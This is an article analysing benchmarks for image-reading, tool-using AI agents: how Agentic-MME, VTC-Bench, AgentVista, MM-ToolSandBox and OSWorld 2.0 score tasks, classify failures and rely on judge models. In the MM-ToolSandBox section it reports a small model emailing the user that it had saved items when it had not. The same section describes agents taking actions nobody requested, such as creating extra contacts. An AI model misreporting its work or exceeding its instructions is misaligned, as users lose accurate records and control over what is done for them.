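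The S-axis is less clear, because the paper describes it in two ways. The main text limits it to web searches, where a checkpoint passes if the query is at least loosely relevant and the results contain the expected information. An appendix defines it more broadly, as whether the agent followed the right plan and called the necessary tools. The published scores fit the narrower definition. Every S score at Level 1, where few tasks need the web, is a multiple of 1/28 after rounding, which suggests that the scores rest on very few checkpoints. A measure of every tool choice would draw on hundreds.

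A third measure, called overthinking, compares the agent's number of calls with a person's:

Overthink = max(0, C_agent − C_human) / (C_human + 1)

C counts the tool calls or blocks of code that produce something new. If a person needs two and the agent uses five, the value is (5 − 2)/3, or 1. An agent that uses fewer than the person scores 0.

Each model worked once with structured tool calls and once by writing its own image-processing code. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

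| | Overall | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.8 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, structured calls | 56.3 | 70.6 | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing code | 49.5 | 64.8 | 41.8 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no tools | 30.2 | 42.9 | 24.6 | 7.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best model tested. In the *Agentic-MME* abstract, the model's accuracy falls from 56.3% overall to 23.0% at Level 3, but the first figure is for structured calls and the second is for code. With structured calls, its Level 3 accuracy is 33.3%, which is also the figure on the project page. The human figures are averages for three people, who could use search engines and had AI models to help them see details.

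Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 42.9% of Level 1 questions without tools, even though annotators had picked details that a similar model overlooked. A direct question may be enough to direct a model to the right part of the image. With structured tool calls, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 70.6% of Level 1 questions but produced an image containing the evidence at only 43.2% of visual checkpoints. One figure can't be subtracted from the other because the first counts questions and the second counts checkpoints, but together they suggest many of its correct answers didn't depend on a good crop.

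Wei and colleagues also tested models with some or all of the tools removed. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, scored 39.8% with no tools, 47.6% with only image tools, 46.7% with only search and 52.2% with both. They argue that at Level 3, using both kinds of tool together improves scores by more than the sum of the gains from each alone. The evidence is weak. For Gemini 3 Flash, the combined gain at Level 3 exceeds that sum by 1.4 percentage points, or about one task. The effect looks much larger for the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-235B, which scored 7.4% at Level 3 without tools, 6.3% with image tools, 11.1% with search and 19.2% with both. But in the paper's main results, the same model scored only 10.1% with both kinds of tool, and Wei and colleagues don't explain the difference.

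Giving the agent parts of the reference solution had a bigger effect. When Gemini 3 Flash received the correct processed images, its overall score rose from 52.2% to 58.4%. When it also received a description of each step, with words that would give away the answer removed, it reached 76.2%. Knowing what to do next helped it more than having the right processed images, at least when the images came first. At Level 3, it still failed almost half the tasks with both kinds of help. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of carrying out a whole task without losing track or compounding errors. They used models such as Gemini 3 Pro to confirm that the tasks were solvable, so the failures may also be partly because Flash, a smaller model, may interpret images less accurately.

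### Missing calls, bad crops and repeated calls

Wei and colleagues sorted each failed attempt by five models into one of seven categories, based on its earliest or most consequential error. The table regroups these categories under the fourfold division, with an extra column for agents that kept calling tools after they could have had the evidence. Figures are percentages of each model's failures, averaged over structured calls and code.

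| Model | Needed tool not called | Bad search query or failed call | Faulty image | Correct image misread | Repeated calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2 | 11.5 | 27.0 | 1.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0 | 6.2 | 22.1 | 2.5 | 27.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.6 | 4.5 | 26.4 | 1.8 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 27.1 | 17.5 | 29.6 | 0.9 | 24.9 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 48.7 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 0.4 | 16.1 |

The second column of figures understates the share of wrong arguments because Wei and colleagues count a crop of the wrong region as a faulty image, although the cause is usually wrong coordinates. Their categories can't separate such a crop from an operation on the right region that made the image unreadable.

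The interface partly explains why models skip tool calls. GPT-5.2 began the required image operation at only 7.6% of Level 1 checkpoints when it had to write code, compared with 79.0% when it used structured calls. It was evidently able to use the tools but rarely did so when it had to program them. With structured calls, its Level 1 accuracy rose only from 45.3% to 49.0%, so getting an agent to call tools more often won't necessarily improve its answers by as much.

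One reason is that many calls produce the wrong image. With structured calls at Level 3, Gemini 3 Pro started the required operation at 87.5% of checkpoints, but its images contained the evidence at only 28.8%. Qwen3-VL-235B's images contained the evidence at 48.4%, yet it answered only 10.1% of the tasks correctly, compared with Gemini's 33.3%. Gemini may have read details from the original photo that its crops missed. Better searching may also have helped, since Gemini passed 18.2% of the search checkpoints and Qwen passed 8.1%. Ranking models by the quality of their crops would therefore give a different order from ranking them by correct answers.

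Misreading a correct image accounts for at most 2.5% of the labelled failures, largely because of how the team chose the tasks. They discarded any task that a strong model couldn't solve from the correct images, which removed many of the cases where misreading would occur. The labelling rule also favours early errors, and misreading comes late. The figures are therefore poor evidence that agents read their own crops reliably.

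The agents that repeated calls wasted a lot of effort. People averaged 2.15 calls per task, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.66 with structured calls and 9.28 with code. GPT-5-mini averaged 12.13 with code and got only 33.5% of answers right. The raw counts are easier to compare than the overthinking scores, which the team seems to have averaged differently across models. For structured calls, Gemini 3 Pro's published score of 0.80 matches the result of applying the formula to its average count. The same calculation gives 1.61 for GPT-5-mini, but its published score is 3.36.

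Step scores also depend on the judge. Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, then had two other models and human experts rescore Gemini 3 Pro's attempts. The V-axis scores ranged from 63.3 to 65.6, and the experts' score was 64.8. This suggests the averages are reliable, but judges can agree on an average while disagreeing about individual steps. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark that covers text and multimodal tasks, compares a judge's scores with those of experts case by case. Having a second model review the first judge's verdicts cut the average error from 0.098 to 0.049.

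### How one wrong parameter spoils a chain

*VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, March 2026) tests longer sequences of image operations, without web search. It provides 32 operations from OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. Its 680 problems include reading degraded text, counting objects, measuring parts and solving geometry questions. Each has a reference sequence of up to ten tool calls, averaging five. In many of these sequences, an operation depends on the output of the one before it.

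The following counting problem is invented, but it uses operations and parameters from the benchmark. A photo shows 12 pale tablets and two larger white stickers on a dark tray. Two pairs of tablets touch, and two other tablets lie in shadow. The agent has to count the tablets, and a sound solution has five steps:

1. Convert the photo to grey, so that each pixel has one brightness value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The tray is at about 50, most tablets and the stickers are at 200, and the shaded tablets are at 130.
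2. Blur the image slightly to remove specks.
3. Apply a threshold of 100, which turns brighter pixels white and the rest black.
4. Erode the white shapes, which trims their edges and separates the touching tablets.
5. Count the connected white shapes and measure their areas. There are 14, and the two largest are the stickers, which leaves 12 tablets.

Now suppose the agent sets the threshold to 150. The shaded tablets turn black along with the tray. The erosion and the count then both work correctly, but on an image with only ten tablets. No later operation can bring the missing ones back. To recover, the agent has to compare the result with the original photo, notice that tablets are missing and go back to the threshold step.

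| Threshold | Erosion | Stickers excluded | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Strong enough | Yes | 12 |
| 150 | Strong enough | Yes | 10 |
| 100 | Too weak | Yes | 10 |
| 150 | Strong enough | No | 12 |

If the erosion is too weak, each touching pair counts as one tablet and the answer is again 10, so the wrong answer doesn't show which parameter was set wrong. In the last row, two errors cancel out and the agent gets the right answer by luck. An evaluator who looked at the black-and-white image after step 4 could see whether tablets were missing or still joined. But the second and fourth runs produce the same image, so explaining why the fourth gives 12 also requires checking whether the agent excluded the stickers.

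VTC-Bench supplies the material to check each use of a visual tool, but its main score, the pass rate, is based only on final answers. About 79% of the questions are multiple choice. If each has four options, guessing would score around 20% on the whole benchmark, close to the 22.1% that the weakest model scored without tools.

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the 19 models, at 51.2% when writing code and 51.0% with structured calls, up from 44.4% without tools. GPT-5.2 rose from 36.0% to 44.6% with code. The open-weight models gained little, and some did worse. For example, the version of Qwen3-VL-235B that doesn't reason at length fell from 36.3% to 33.7% with code.

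Tools were most useful for simple repairs. On degraded text, Gemini 3 Pro went from 27 correct answers out of 50 to 37 when it could write code. On counting problems, it dropped from 36 out of 85 to 31. Zhu and colleagues attribute losses of this kind to operations that need precise settings. In the tablet example, a model may make a good estimate of 12 from looking at the photo, then abandon it because a badly set tool returns 10.

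Zhu and colleagues don't count each of the four kinds of error, but their other measurements give some indication of how common they are. The leading models rarely failed to call tools altogether. With structured calls, Gemini 3 Pro used at least one tool in 94% of problems, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. However, these figures include problems where a model used only one tool, even if the reference solution needs five. The models mostly used a few familiar operations, such as zooming and rotating, and seldom tried many of the others.

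Two failed attempts illustrate errors later in the chain. In one, the agent drew a circle and lines on the image at guessed positions, when it should first have extracted the coordinates. It chose unsuitable tools and gave them the wrong arguments. In the other, the agent took a tool's preliminary output as its answer without comparing it with the original image, and missed the real target. The same comparison would have revealed the missing tablets. Chen and colleagues found that benchmarks rarely test whether agents make such checks.

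Many tool calls did not feed into the final answer. Zhu and colleagues traced each final output back to the calls it depended on. GPT-5.2 made an average of 13.2 calls per problem, but its output depended on only 2.2 of them. Gemini 3 Pro made 5.0, and its output depended on 1.8. The extra calls may be blind trial and error, as Zhu and colleagues interpret them, but some could be useful inspections. For example, an agent can learn from an edge map that a plan won't work, even if no later step uses the map.

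The researchers also put the reference sequence of tools into the prompt for three models. Scores rose by a limited amount for Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen3-VL model, and hardly at all for DeepEyes, a small model trained to use image tools. Choosing the right operations therefore seems to be only part of the difficulty.

### Cluttered photos and mixed tools

The tablet tray is a tidy scene with one clear question, but *AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary photos, screenshots and diagrams in which the important detail is often small and surrounded by clutter. In one task, someone renovating a home supplies several photos. The agent has to match flooring styles between them, check that it has the right room, find the product's specifications online, and calculate the cost from the room size and pack size.

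The team started with more than 300,000 images and ended with 209 tasks. They removed tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve without tools and kept only those in which an agent had to alternate between at least two kinds of tool. Agents could search the web, search for images, open pages and run code, including code to crop or measure images. They had a limit of 30 rounds of tool calls. GPT-5 averaged 12.7 rounds on these tasks, compared with 2.9 to 4.6 on five earlier multimodal benchmarks.

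Gemini 3 Pro again came first, with 27.3% of answers correct. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each reached 24.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 18.2%. Nearly all the models did better on tasks with several images than on those with one. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 36.8% with several images and 23.7% with one. Extra photos often showed a detail from a better angle, so more visual input didn't make the tasks harder overall.

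The number of tasks solved with different tools shows how much the benefit depends on the model:

| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57 of 209 | 37 of 209 |
| Search and web pages only | 55 | 28 |
| Image processing only | 42 | 36 |
| None | 38 | 28 |

Gemini did almost as well with search alone as with all the tools. Su and colleagues suggest that it can see what it needs in the original images and mainly lacks facts. Claude gained from image processing but not from search alone. A difference of one or two tasks could easily be chance, so the table doesn't show that either model benefits from combining the tools. The larger differences do show that "tool use" is more than one ability.

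Gemini 3 Flash often reached a correct answer when given repeated attempts, but it couldn't reliably select that answer. It solved 21.1% of tasks on its first attempt, and at least one of 16 attempts was correct on 51.7%. When it had to choose the best of its 16 answers, it scored 30.6%. Some of the 51.7% may be lucky guesses, because the grader checks only the final answer.

AgentVista has no checkpoints for individual steps. Instead, Su and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash read the records of four models' failed attempts and assign each failure a cause. The most common cause for all four models was visual misidentification, followed by knowledge hallucination, in which the model relies on false information. The other named categories are failed tool calls, calculation errors and misunderstood instructions.

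Visual misidentification can fall into more than one of the four categories. An agent that identifies the wrong type of flooring may never have zoomed in, may have cropped the wrong room, or may have misread a good crop. Su and colleagues examined failed cases and report that the best agents can often zoom in on the relevant area but still fail when it is blurry or the difference is subtle. In these cases the agent uses the tool correctly but misreads the image, although the result also depends on the photo, since cropping can't restore detail that the camera didn't capture.

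AgentVista's result is compatible with Agentic-MME's, even though misreading a correct image accounted for almost none of the failures there. Agentic-MME excludes tasks that a strong model can't solve from the correct crops, while AgentVista favours subtle visual details. Agentic-MME also has separate categories for a missing crop, a bad crop and a misread crop, all of which could count as visual misidentification in AgentVista. AgentVista's labels are less certain too, because the model that assigns them may not notice that another model has misread a blurred detail if it can't make out the detail itself.

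All three benchmarks tested models from early 2026 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the best agents at the end of the year. Their findings about measurement should stay relevant for longer, especially that the mix of errors depends heavily on which tasks the designers keep.

### Valid routes that differ from the reference

Scoring individual steps requires deciding what counts as a correct step. *Agent-X* (Ashraf, 2026), which also evaluates each reasoning step and tool use, reports that even the best models had less than 50% full-chain success. A figure like this is hard to interpret without knowing how the benchmark scores a sound step that is missing from the reference solution.

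The headline scores in Agentic-MME, VTC-Bench and AgentVista depend only on the final answer, so they don't penalize an unusual route. The additional scores for the steps could. V_true in Agentic-MME is fairly tolerant, since the agent can crop and rotate in either order as long as one of its images shows the evidence. But an agent that reads the estate agent's sign directly from the original photo produces no new image, so it fails the checkpoint even though it has the right name. An agent that already knows Brooks Brothers was founded in 1818 may also fail a search checkpoint for the founding year.

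These agents lose credit for skipping a step they didn't need. This is reasonable for measuring tool use but misleading as a measure of how well agents solve visual problems. The overthinking score has the opposite bias. It never penalizes a shortcut, but it treats a careful second look the same as a pointless repeated crop.

VTC-Bench compares the number of tool calls an agent makes with the number in the reference solution, ignoring which tools the agent called. If the reference has five calls, an agent that solves the problem in two has an error of 3, while one that makes five irrelevant calls has an error of 0. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 5.04 calls, the same as the reference solutions, but its count on individual problems was off by an average of 3.9.

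Gemini 3 Flash made only 1.9 calls per problem and passed 50.7% of the problems, almost the same as Pro. Zhu and colleagues describe its short chains as a sign that it stops too early. They have some support for this, since its attempts with more than two steps were more accurate than its average. But the model chose when to continue, so those problems may have differed in other ways. Its overall pass rate suggests that many problems don't need the full reference sequence. Gemini 3 Pro drafted those sequences, and researchers then checked them. Checking can confirm that a sequence works, but not that it is the shortest or the only one.

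For the tablets, an agent could replace the fixed threshold with an adaptive one, which compares each pixel with its surroundings and may keep the shaded tablets without finding the right brightness value. A checker that required the reference operations would reject this valid solution, a false negative. A checker that tested for 12 separate tablets in the image before the final count would accept it, and would still detect the error of the agent that lost two tablets and counted two stickers.

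## Failure analysis of agents that must act on what they see in images

An assistant often has to act on what it reads in an image, such as when it turns a photo of an event poster into a calendar entry. If it misreads a digit in the date, the entry will be wrong. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such tasks in *MM-ToolSandBox* and sorted their failures by cause. Apple released the benchmark in July 2026 and revised it in August.

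It consists of 258 conversations between an agent and a simulated user, played by GPT-5.4. The user makes two to five requests and sends three to six images, either all at once or as the conversation goes on. The agent can use 511 tools in 16 simulated apps, including email, notes, shopping and payments. In some conversations, the user changes their mind or gives a wrong detail that an image contradicts. GPT-5.4 can't see the images, so it can't help the agent read them.

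Every agent ran in the same harness, with the same instructions, a Python interpreter and a limit of 100 steps. This makes it easier to attribute differences in score to the models, but any fault in the harness affects all of them.

### From a screenshot to a saved note

In one task, the user shares a crowded screenshot of Vivado, a chip design program, in the conversation, and the agent has to save a part number from it in a note. The agent reads the number. It isn't told in advance which tools exist, so it searches for ones that handle notes and reads their documentation. It then writes a line of Python that calls create_note with the text. The simulated app adds the note to its database and returns a success message.

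Claude Opus 4.5 did all of this correctly except for the part number. The screen showed xcku3p-ffva676-1-e, but the agent wrote xc7z0p-ffvd970-1-e. The tool could not detect the mistake, and the agent never compared its note with the screenshot.

The benchmark scores each run in two ways. A program compares the changes in the database with the expected ones and gives a partial score between 0 and 1, called Entity F1. It scores free text by how much of it matches, so a misread part number in an otherwise correct note may cost little. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also reviews the conversation, the tool results and the images, and marks five criteria:

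- The agent carried out the main action.
- It followed every detail of the instructions.
- It used tools validly.
- It did nothing the user hadn't asked for.
- Its information is correct.

A run succeeds only if it passes all five criteria, so the success rate is a measure of strict completion. The Vivado run passed the first criterion and failed the last.

### Main results

| Model | Success rate (%) | Entity F1 | Average steps |
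|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8 | 0.848 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 0.847 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 41.5 | 0.865 | 36.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.5 | 0.817 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 29.1 | 0.794 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.3 | 0.793 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.9 | 0.792 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.6 | 0.641 | 54.5 |

Claude Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025 and the other models in the table from the first half of 2026.

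Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 29.1% to 36.1% at the medium setting and 41.5% at the high setting, and used about twice as many tokens. The gain could come from better plans or more careful reading, and the scores don't separate the two.

GPT-5.4 had the highest Entity F1 but succeeded less often than Opus. Its databases ended up slightly closer to the expected state, but it made more small errors that the judge counts as failures. For both models, about half of the runs with an Entity F1 of at least 0.8 still failed.

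### How the failures were classified

Ma and colleagues sorted each failed run into one of four categories based on which criteria it failed. A factual error means the agent carried out the main action but got information wrong. A task failure means it never completed the main action. Incomplete execution means the agent got the facts right but missed part of the instructions, such as one item on a list. Uncontrolled behaviour means the only fault was an unrequested action, such as creating an extra contact.

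| Model | Failed runs | Factual error | Task failure | Incomplete execution | Uncontrolled behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 132 | 53.0% | 23.5% | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 50.3% | 23.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151 | 49.0% | 33.8% | 9.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 50.9% | 31.7% | 7.2% | 10.2% |

Ma and colleagues interpret the factual errors as cases in which the agent knew what to do but misread an image. They conclude that capable models struggle mainly with reading images precisely, rather than with using tools.

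However, the accuracy criterion also covers fabricated claims and information that doesn't match the database, and a wrong total may come from bad arithmetic. Of Opus's 70 factual errors, the paper describes 29 as misidentified objects and 16 as misread fine text, and doesn't explain the other 25. The 45 documented reading errors therefore make up 34% of Opus's failures. The share would be 53% only if the other 25 were reading errors too.

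Misreadings can also be counted under other categories. If an agent misreads a product's name and then can't find the product in the shop to buy it, the run counts as a task failure.

### From planning errors to reading errors

The mix of failures changes with model size. For Qwen3.5-4B, task failures made up 51% of all failures. In a typical case, the slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B correctly identified nappies, a stacking toy and a plastic bat in the user's photos but never called the tools to save them. It then sent an email claiming it had, while the cart and wish list were still empty. For Qwen3.5-27B, task failures fell to 30%, and factual errors became the largest category at 51%.

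These percentages are shares of all failures, which are less common with larger models. Task failures fell from about 45% of conversations with the 4B model to about 20% with the 27B model and 12% with Opus. Factual errors also fell, from about 33% of conversations with the 27B model to 27% with Opus, even though their share of failures rose slightly. Larger models don't read worse, but their planning appears to have improved more than their reading.

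The classification could produce much of this shift, because a run that never completes the main action can't count as a factual error. Suppose two models each misread an image in 40% of conversations. The weaker one fails the main action in half of its conversations and the stronger one in a tenth, independently of the misreadings. Factual errors would then account for 29% of the weaker model's failures and 78% of the stronger one's, although both read equally well. A developer can still use the published shares to decide which visible problem to work on next, but they don't measure how reading ability changes with size.

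The trend also stops early within the Qwen family, where the 397B model had almost the same success rate and mix of failures as the 27B model.

A training experiment supports the claim that small models mainly need help with carrying out tasks. In *MintAct*, also from Apple, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to operate screens and call tools, which raised its MM-ToolSandBox success rate from 3.1% to 24.5%. When they tested the first two stages of training separately, training on single steps, mostly locating things on a screen, reduced the score to 0.0%, while training on records of multi-step tasks raised it to 21.7%. The experiment doesn't show that better reading would be useless, because finding a button is a different skill from reading a part number. The model may also have partly learned how these particular tools work, since the multi-step training took place in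 the same simulated apps.

*SCOPE* (Hindsbo, Ehsani and Mishra, 2026) found a similar shift in agents that control a security-style camera. The system uses one model to plan and another to look at the image, so the researchers could change each separately. With larger planners, fewer failures came from invented facts and wrong tool arguments, and mistakes by the vision model became the largest remaining group. Counting every failure the judge attributed to vision as a success would raise average accuracy from 66.2% to 82.0%.

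Replacing the vision model gave a less clear result. With a 30B planner, moving from Moondream2 to the newer Moondream3 raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 73.8%, and accuracy on reading text from 53.7% to 77.8%. With an 80B planner, average accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3% because losses on other tasks outweighed the gains in reading text. Vision may limit the stronger planners, but the newer vision model didn't reliably improve accuracy.

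Other benchmarks give different proportions. In *EgoBench* (2026), which tests tool use with first-person video, misunderstood visual information and faulty logic together caused most failures. The proportions also differ for desktop and web tasks, so the figure of about half applies to MM-ToolSandBox, not to multimodal agents in general.

### Memory for several images

Success rates were about 20 percentage points lower when the user sent all the images in the first message than when they arrived over several turns. Images sent over several turns usually arrive with the request that needs them, but when they all come at the start, a later request may refer to one the agent saw dozens of tool calls ago. Ma and colleagues conclude that working memory for several images is a major bottleneck.

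However, the comparison is between different tasks, not the same task with the images sent at different times. A model chose arrival patterns to suit each group of images, so tasks with all the images at the start may have been harder in other ways. For Opus, tasks that require filtering or combining information from several images were nearly twice as hard as tasks that require looking up one thing after another. If more of the filtering and combining tasks had all their images at the start, the type of reasoning would explain part of the gap.

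The harness may also contribute. It instructs agents not to use tools to reopen images already in the conversation, and to extract what they can and proceed when text is small or hard to read. Ma and colleagues describe cropping and other image tools as the agent's own choice, but an agent that follows these instructions closely may avoid a second look that would have corrected its mistake. In the Vivado task, for example, cropping the image to the part number might have been enough. Running the same tasks without these two instructions would show how much they affect memory and reading.

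More images in a conversation also lowered the success rates of Opus, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B, while Kimi K2.6 stayed fairly stable. Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *TokenSwap*, a controlled test. They replaced words in exam questions, such as "cards" or "gas tank", with pictures of the same things, so each question existed with and without images. Accuracy fell by an average of 13.5 points with one picture and around 20 with more. These questions require no memory of a long conversation, so some of the difficulty with several images probably comes from recognizing them.

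*MemEye* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 ways of giving agents a memory for images over many sessions. Written descriptions helped agents keep track of changes but often lost fine detail. Stored images kept the detail, but agents had trouble telling which one showed the current state. Finding the right images did not fully solve the problem. When GPT-5.4-mini received exactly the images it needed, it scored 0.67 on questions about a single fact but only 0.56 on questions about something that had changed.

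### Which images are hardest

The table shows success rates, in percent, by the type of image in the conversation. Some conversations contain more than one type.

| Image type | Conversations | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, charts and tables | 121 | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| Photos with a lot of text | 100 | 48.0 | 41.5 | 38.4 |
| Photos with little text | 71 | 33.8 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
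| Software screenshots | 43 | 37.2 | 30.2 | 23.3 |

All six models with published figures did best on documents. Ma and colleagues write that every model did worst on software screenshots, but Opus did slightly worse on photos with little text. That exception fits the breakdown of Opus's factual errors, in which misidentified objects outnumber misread text.

Hua and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much more when they replaced words with pictures of the objects than when they replaced them with pictures of the written words. Many of these errors would therefore remain even with better text recognition.

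### Finding tools and calling them

An agent with 511 tools available might fail because it can't find the right one. Ma and colleagues compared the tools each agent found with those in a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 86.9% of them and Opus found 87.9%, yet Sonnet succeeded on only 33.7% of tasks and Opus on 48.8%. The two models found tools at such similar rates that this can't explain the gap in success. Finding tools may matter more for weaker models, since GLM-4.6V found only 70.4%. These figures understate how well an agent finds tools if it took a different valid route.

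Merging the 511 tools into as few as 30 with the same functions did not consistently change success rates. These agents search for a few tools at a time and can correct a poor choice, unlike the models that wrote whole plans in *Agent Planning Benchmark*.

The agents normally wrote code, but Ma and colleagues also tested structured tool calls. Sonnet scored 7.7 points higher with code and Qwen3.5-397B 6.6 higher, while Kimi K2.6 scored higher with structured calls. GPT-5.4's difference of 1.2 points is about the size of its variation between repeated runs. In Agentic-MME, GPT-5.2 often skipped image operations when it had to write code for them, so the better interface seems to depend on the model and the kind of tool.

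Agents did far worse when they had to build their own interface. In 50 modified tasks, the user would choose only by clicking on screens the agent had designed, with product cards, lists and buttons. Kimi K2.6 succeeded on 26% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 on only 2%. Kimi K2.6 had succeeded on 45% of the same tasks in text. The agents often produced screens that didn't work and kept retrying.

### How reliable the judge is

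Three experts independently assessed 100 runs by five agents. By majority vote, they passed 44 runs, while the judge passed 34. The judge failed 12 of the 44 runs that the experts passed and passed 2 of the 56 that they failed, so the published success rates are probably too low.

Other judges were more lenient. Opus scored 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash as the judge and 58.5% with Qwen3.5-397B. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than any individual score. Excluding conversations in which the simulated user misbehaved raised Opus only to 50.4%.

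The failure categories rest on weaker evidence than the ranking. The experts gave each run a single pass or fail, so the study didn't check whether the judge marked the five criteria correctly. A strict judge may be more likely to fail a run over a detail than to miss a completed main action. If so, its false negatives would inflate the counts of factual errors and incomplete execution more than the count of task failures.

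### What replacing images with correct text would show

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about reading comes from the judge's labels, not from a controlled experiment. To check that each task was solvable, they gave Opus the expected database changes, the success criteria and the list of tools. Reviewers then examined the tasks Opus failed and corrected or removed the faulty ones. With the extra information, Opus could complete tasks that it often failed otherwise. But that information included much of the plan as well as the facts, so the check doesn't show how many failures came from misreading. Using Opus for this check may also have favoured Claude models in the final benchmark.

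A direct experiment would run each task twice, once with the images alone and once with a complete, correct transcription or description added to each image. In the Vivado task, the added text would have to include everything on the screen, because supplying only the part number would also tell the agent which detail mattered.

If all 70 of Opus's factual errors were misreadings and nothing else was wrong with those runs, giving it the correct text would raise its success rate from 48.8% to about 76%. A much smaller rise would mean many of those runs had other faults, or the agent couldn't use the text. A larger rise would mean misreading had also caused failures in the other categories.

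Two smaller experiments of this kind gave different results. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of agents in simulated environments, a GPT-5.2 planner succeeded on 62.0% of tasks when a vision model listed the visible objects and 74.0% when the simulator supplied a correct list. Correct perception removed about a third of the failures, but the set had only 45 tasks. In *OmniSmartHome* (2026), which tests smart-home agents, correct information about people and sounds raised one model's accuracy on the user's goal only from 47.1% to 51.1%, removing about 8% of the failures. Many of the model's failures had other causes, such as choosing the wrong action after perceiving the situation correctly.

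Even a large improvement wouldn't prove that the agent had misread the images, because models can read text correctly and still fail to use it. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, had models transcribe images of text and then answer questions about them. On questions where Qwen3-VL-8B had transcribed the answer correctly, it got 66.4% right from its own transcript but only 55.7% from the image. The gap was 3.6 points for GPT-6.1, and Gemini 4 had none, so the problem may matter less for newer models.

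Images can also make models reason less. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found that some models wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter when the same question was given as an image instead of text, often skipping the calculation. Replacing the image with text could therefore improve results by restoring the reasoning.

A third version of the experiment would help with both problems. The agent would first transcribe or describe each image, then work from its own text. If its own text helped as much as the correct text, the agent could already read the images. If only the correct text helped, misreading would be the more likely cause. To test memory, researchers could supply the correct text when the image arrives and, in some runs, repeat it just before the agent needs it. If the repetition helped, that would suggest a memory problem, since the agent would already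 have had the correct information.

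## Long desktop tasks

The agents in MM-ToolSandBox took about 40 steps per conversation and acted through functions written for software to call. Office work on a real desktop can take hundreds of steps in programs designed for people. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, tests agents on work of that length, and its designers identified the causes of many failures.

### From short tasks to whole workflows

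The original *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks in real web and desktop programs. Most are short, with agents needing about 30 tool calls on average, and only 101 involve more than one program. At launch, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. Models failed mainly because they clicked in the wrong places and didn't know how the programs worked. Users later reported faulty tasks, and *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) presented a corrected version. By mid-2026, leading agents completed roughly 80% or more. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.3%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026).

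OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, each a complete piece of work such as filing an expense claim or rebuilding a machine part from a drawing. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to the research group Epoch AI. The designers built 31 websites, many imitating familiar services, such as MailHub for Gmail and TeamChat for Slack, so every agent starts with the same emails, messages and bank records. At the end of a run, a checker tests the files and websites against weighted checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. Programs score most checkpoints, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the rest, which make up 11.5% of the score. In a sample of 20 tasks, it agreed with people on 98.5% of the checkpoints it judged.

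In ten tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working, such as a chat message that changes a budget. In six, the agent should notice that something is missing or wrong and ask a simulated user, also played by Sonnet 4.6. In one of these six, the agent applies for a US visa document. The applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000, so an agent that fills in and submits the form without asking risks a rejection.

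Most of the 108 tasks have neither feature. More common requirements are combining facts from several sources (46 tasks), doing precise visual work (45), inferring information that the instructions leave out (43) and keeping track of many items (43). A task can have several of these requirements.

### Launch results from June 2026

All the agents saw the desktop only through screenshots and could take up to 500 steps, each a round of observing and acting. In the single-action setup, the agent makes one tool call per step, while in the batched setup it can make several before it sees the screen again. The table gives averages per task for five of the seven models in their different setups.

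| Model and setup | Strict completion (%) | Partial score (%) | Tool calls | Steps | Output tokens (thousands) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6 | 54.8 | 482 | 103 | 224 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2 | 48.9 | 597 | 161 | 150 | $34 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0 | 49.5 | 150 | 95 | 37 | $26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single | 18.5 | 49.3 | 191 | 191 | 260 | $76 |
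| Claude Opus 4.7, single | 13.9 | 49.1 | 318 | 318 | 151 | $36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single | 8.3 | 41.5 | 253 | 253 | 186 | $22 |
| MiniMax M3, single | 4.6 | 22.3 | 327 | 327 | 71 | $2 |

Opus 4.8 thus completed about four fifths of the tasks on the first OSWorld and one fifth on the second.

The designers also broke down strict completion by the time a skilled person would need, for four models that didn't include Opus 4.8.

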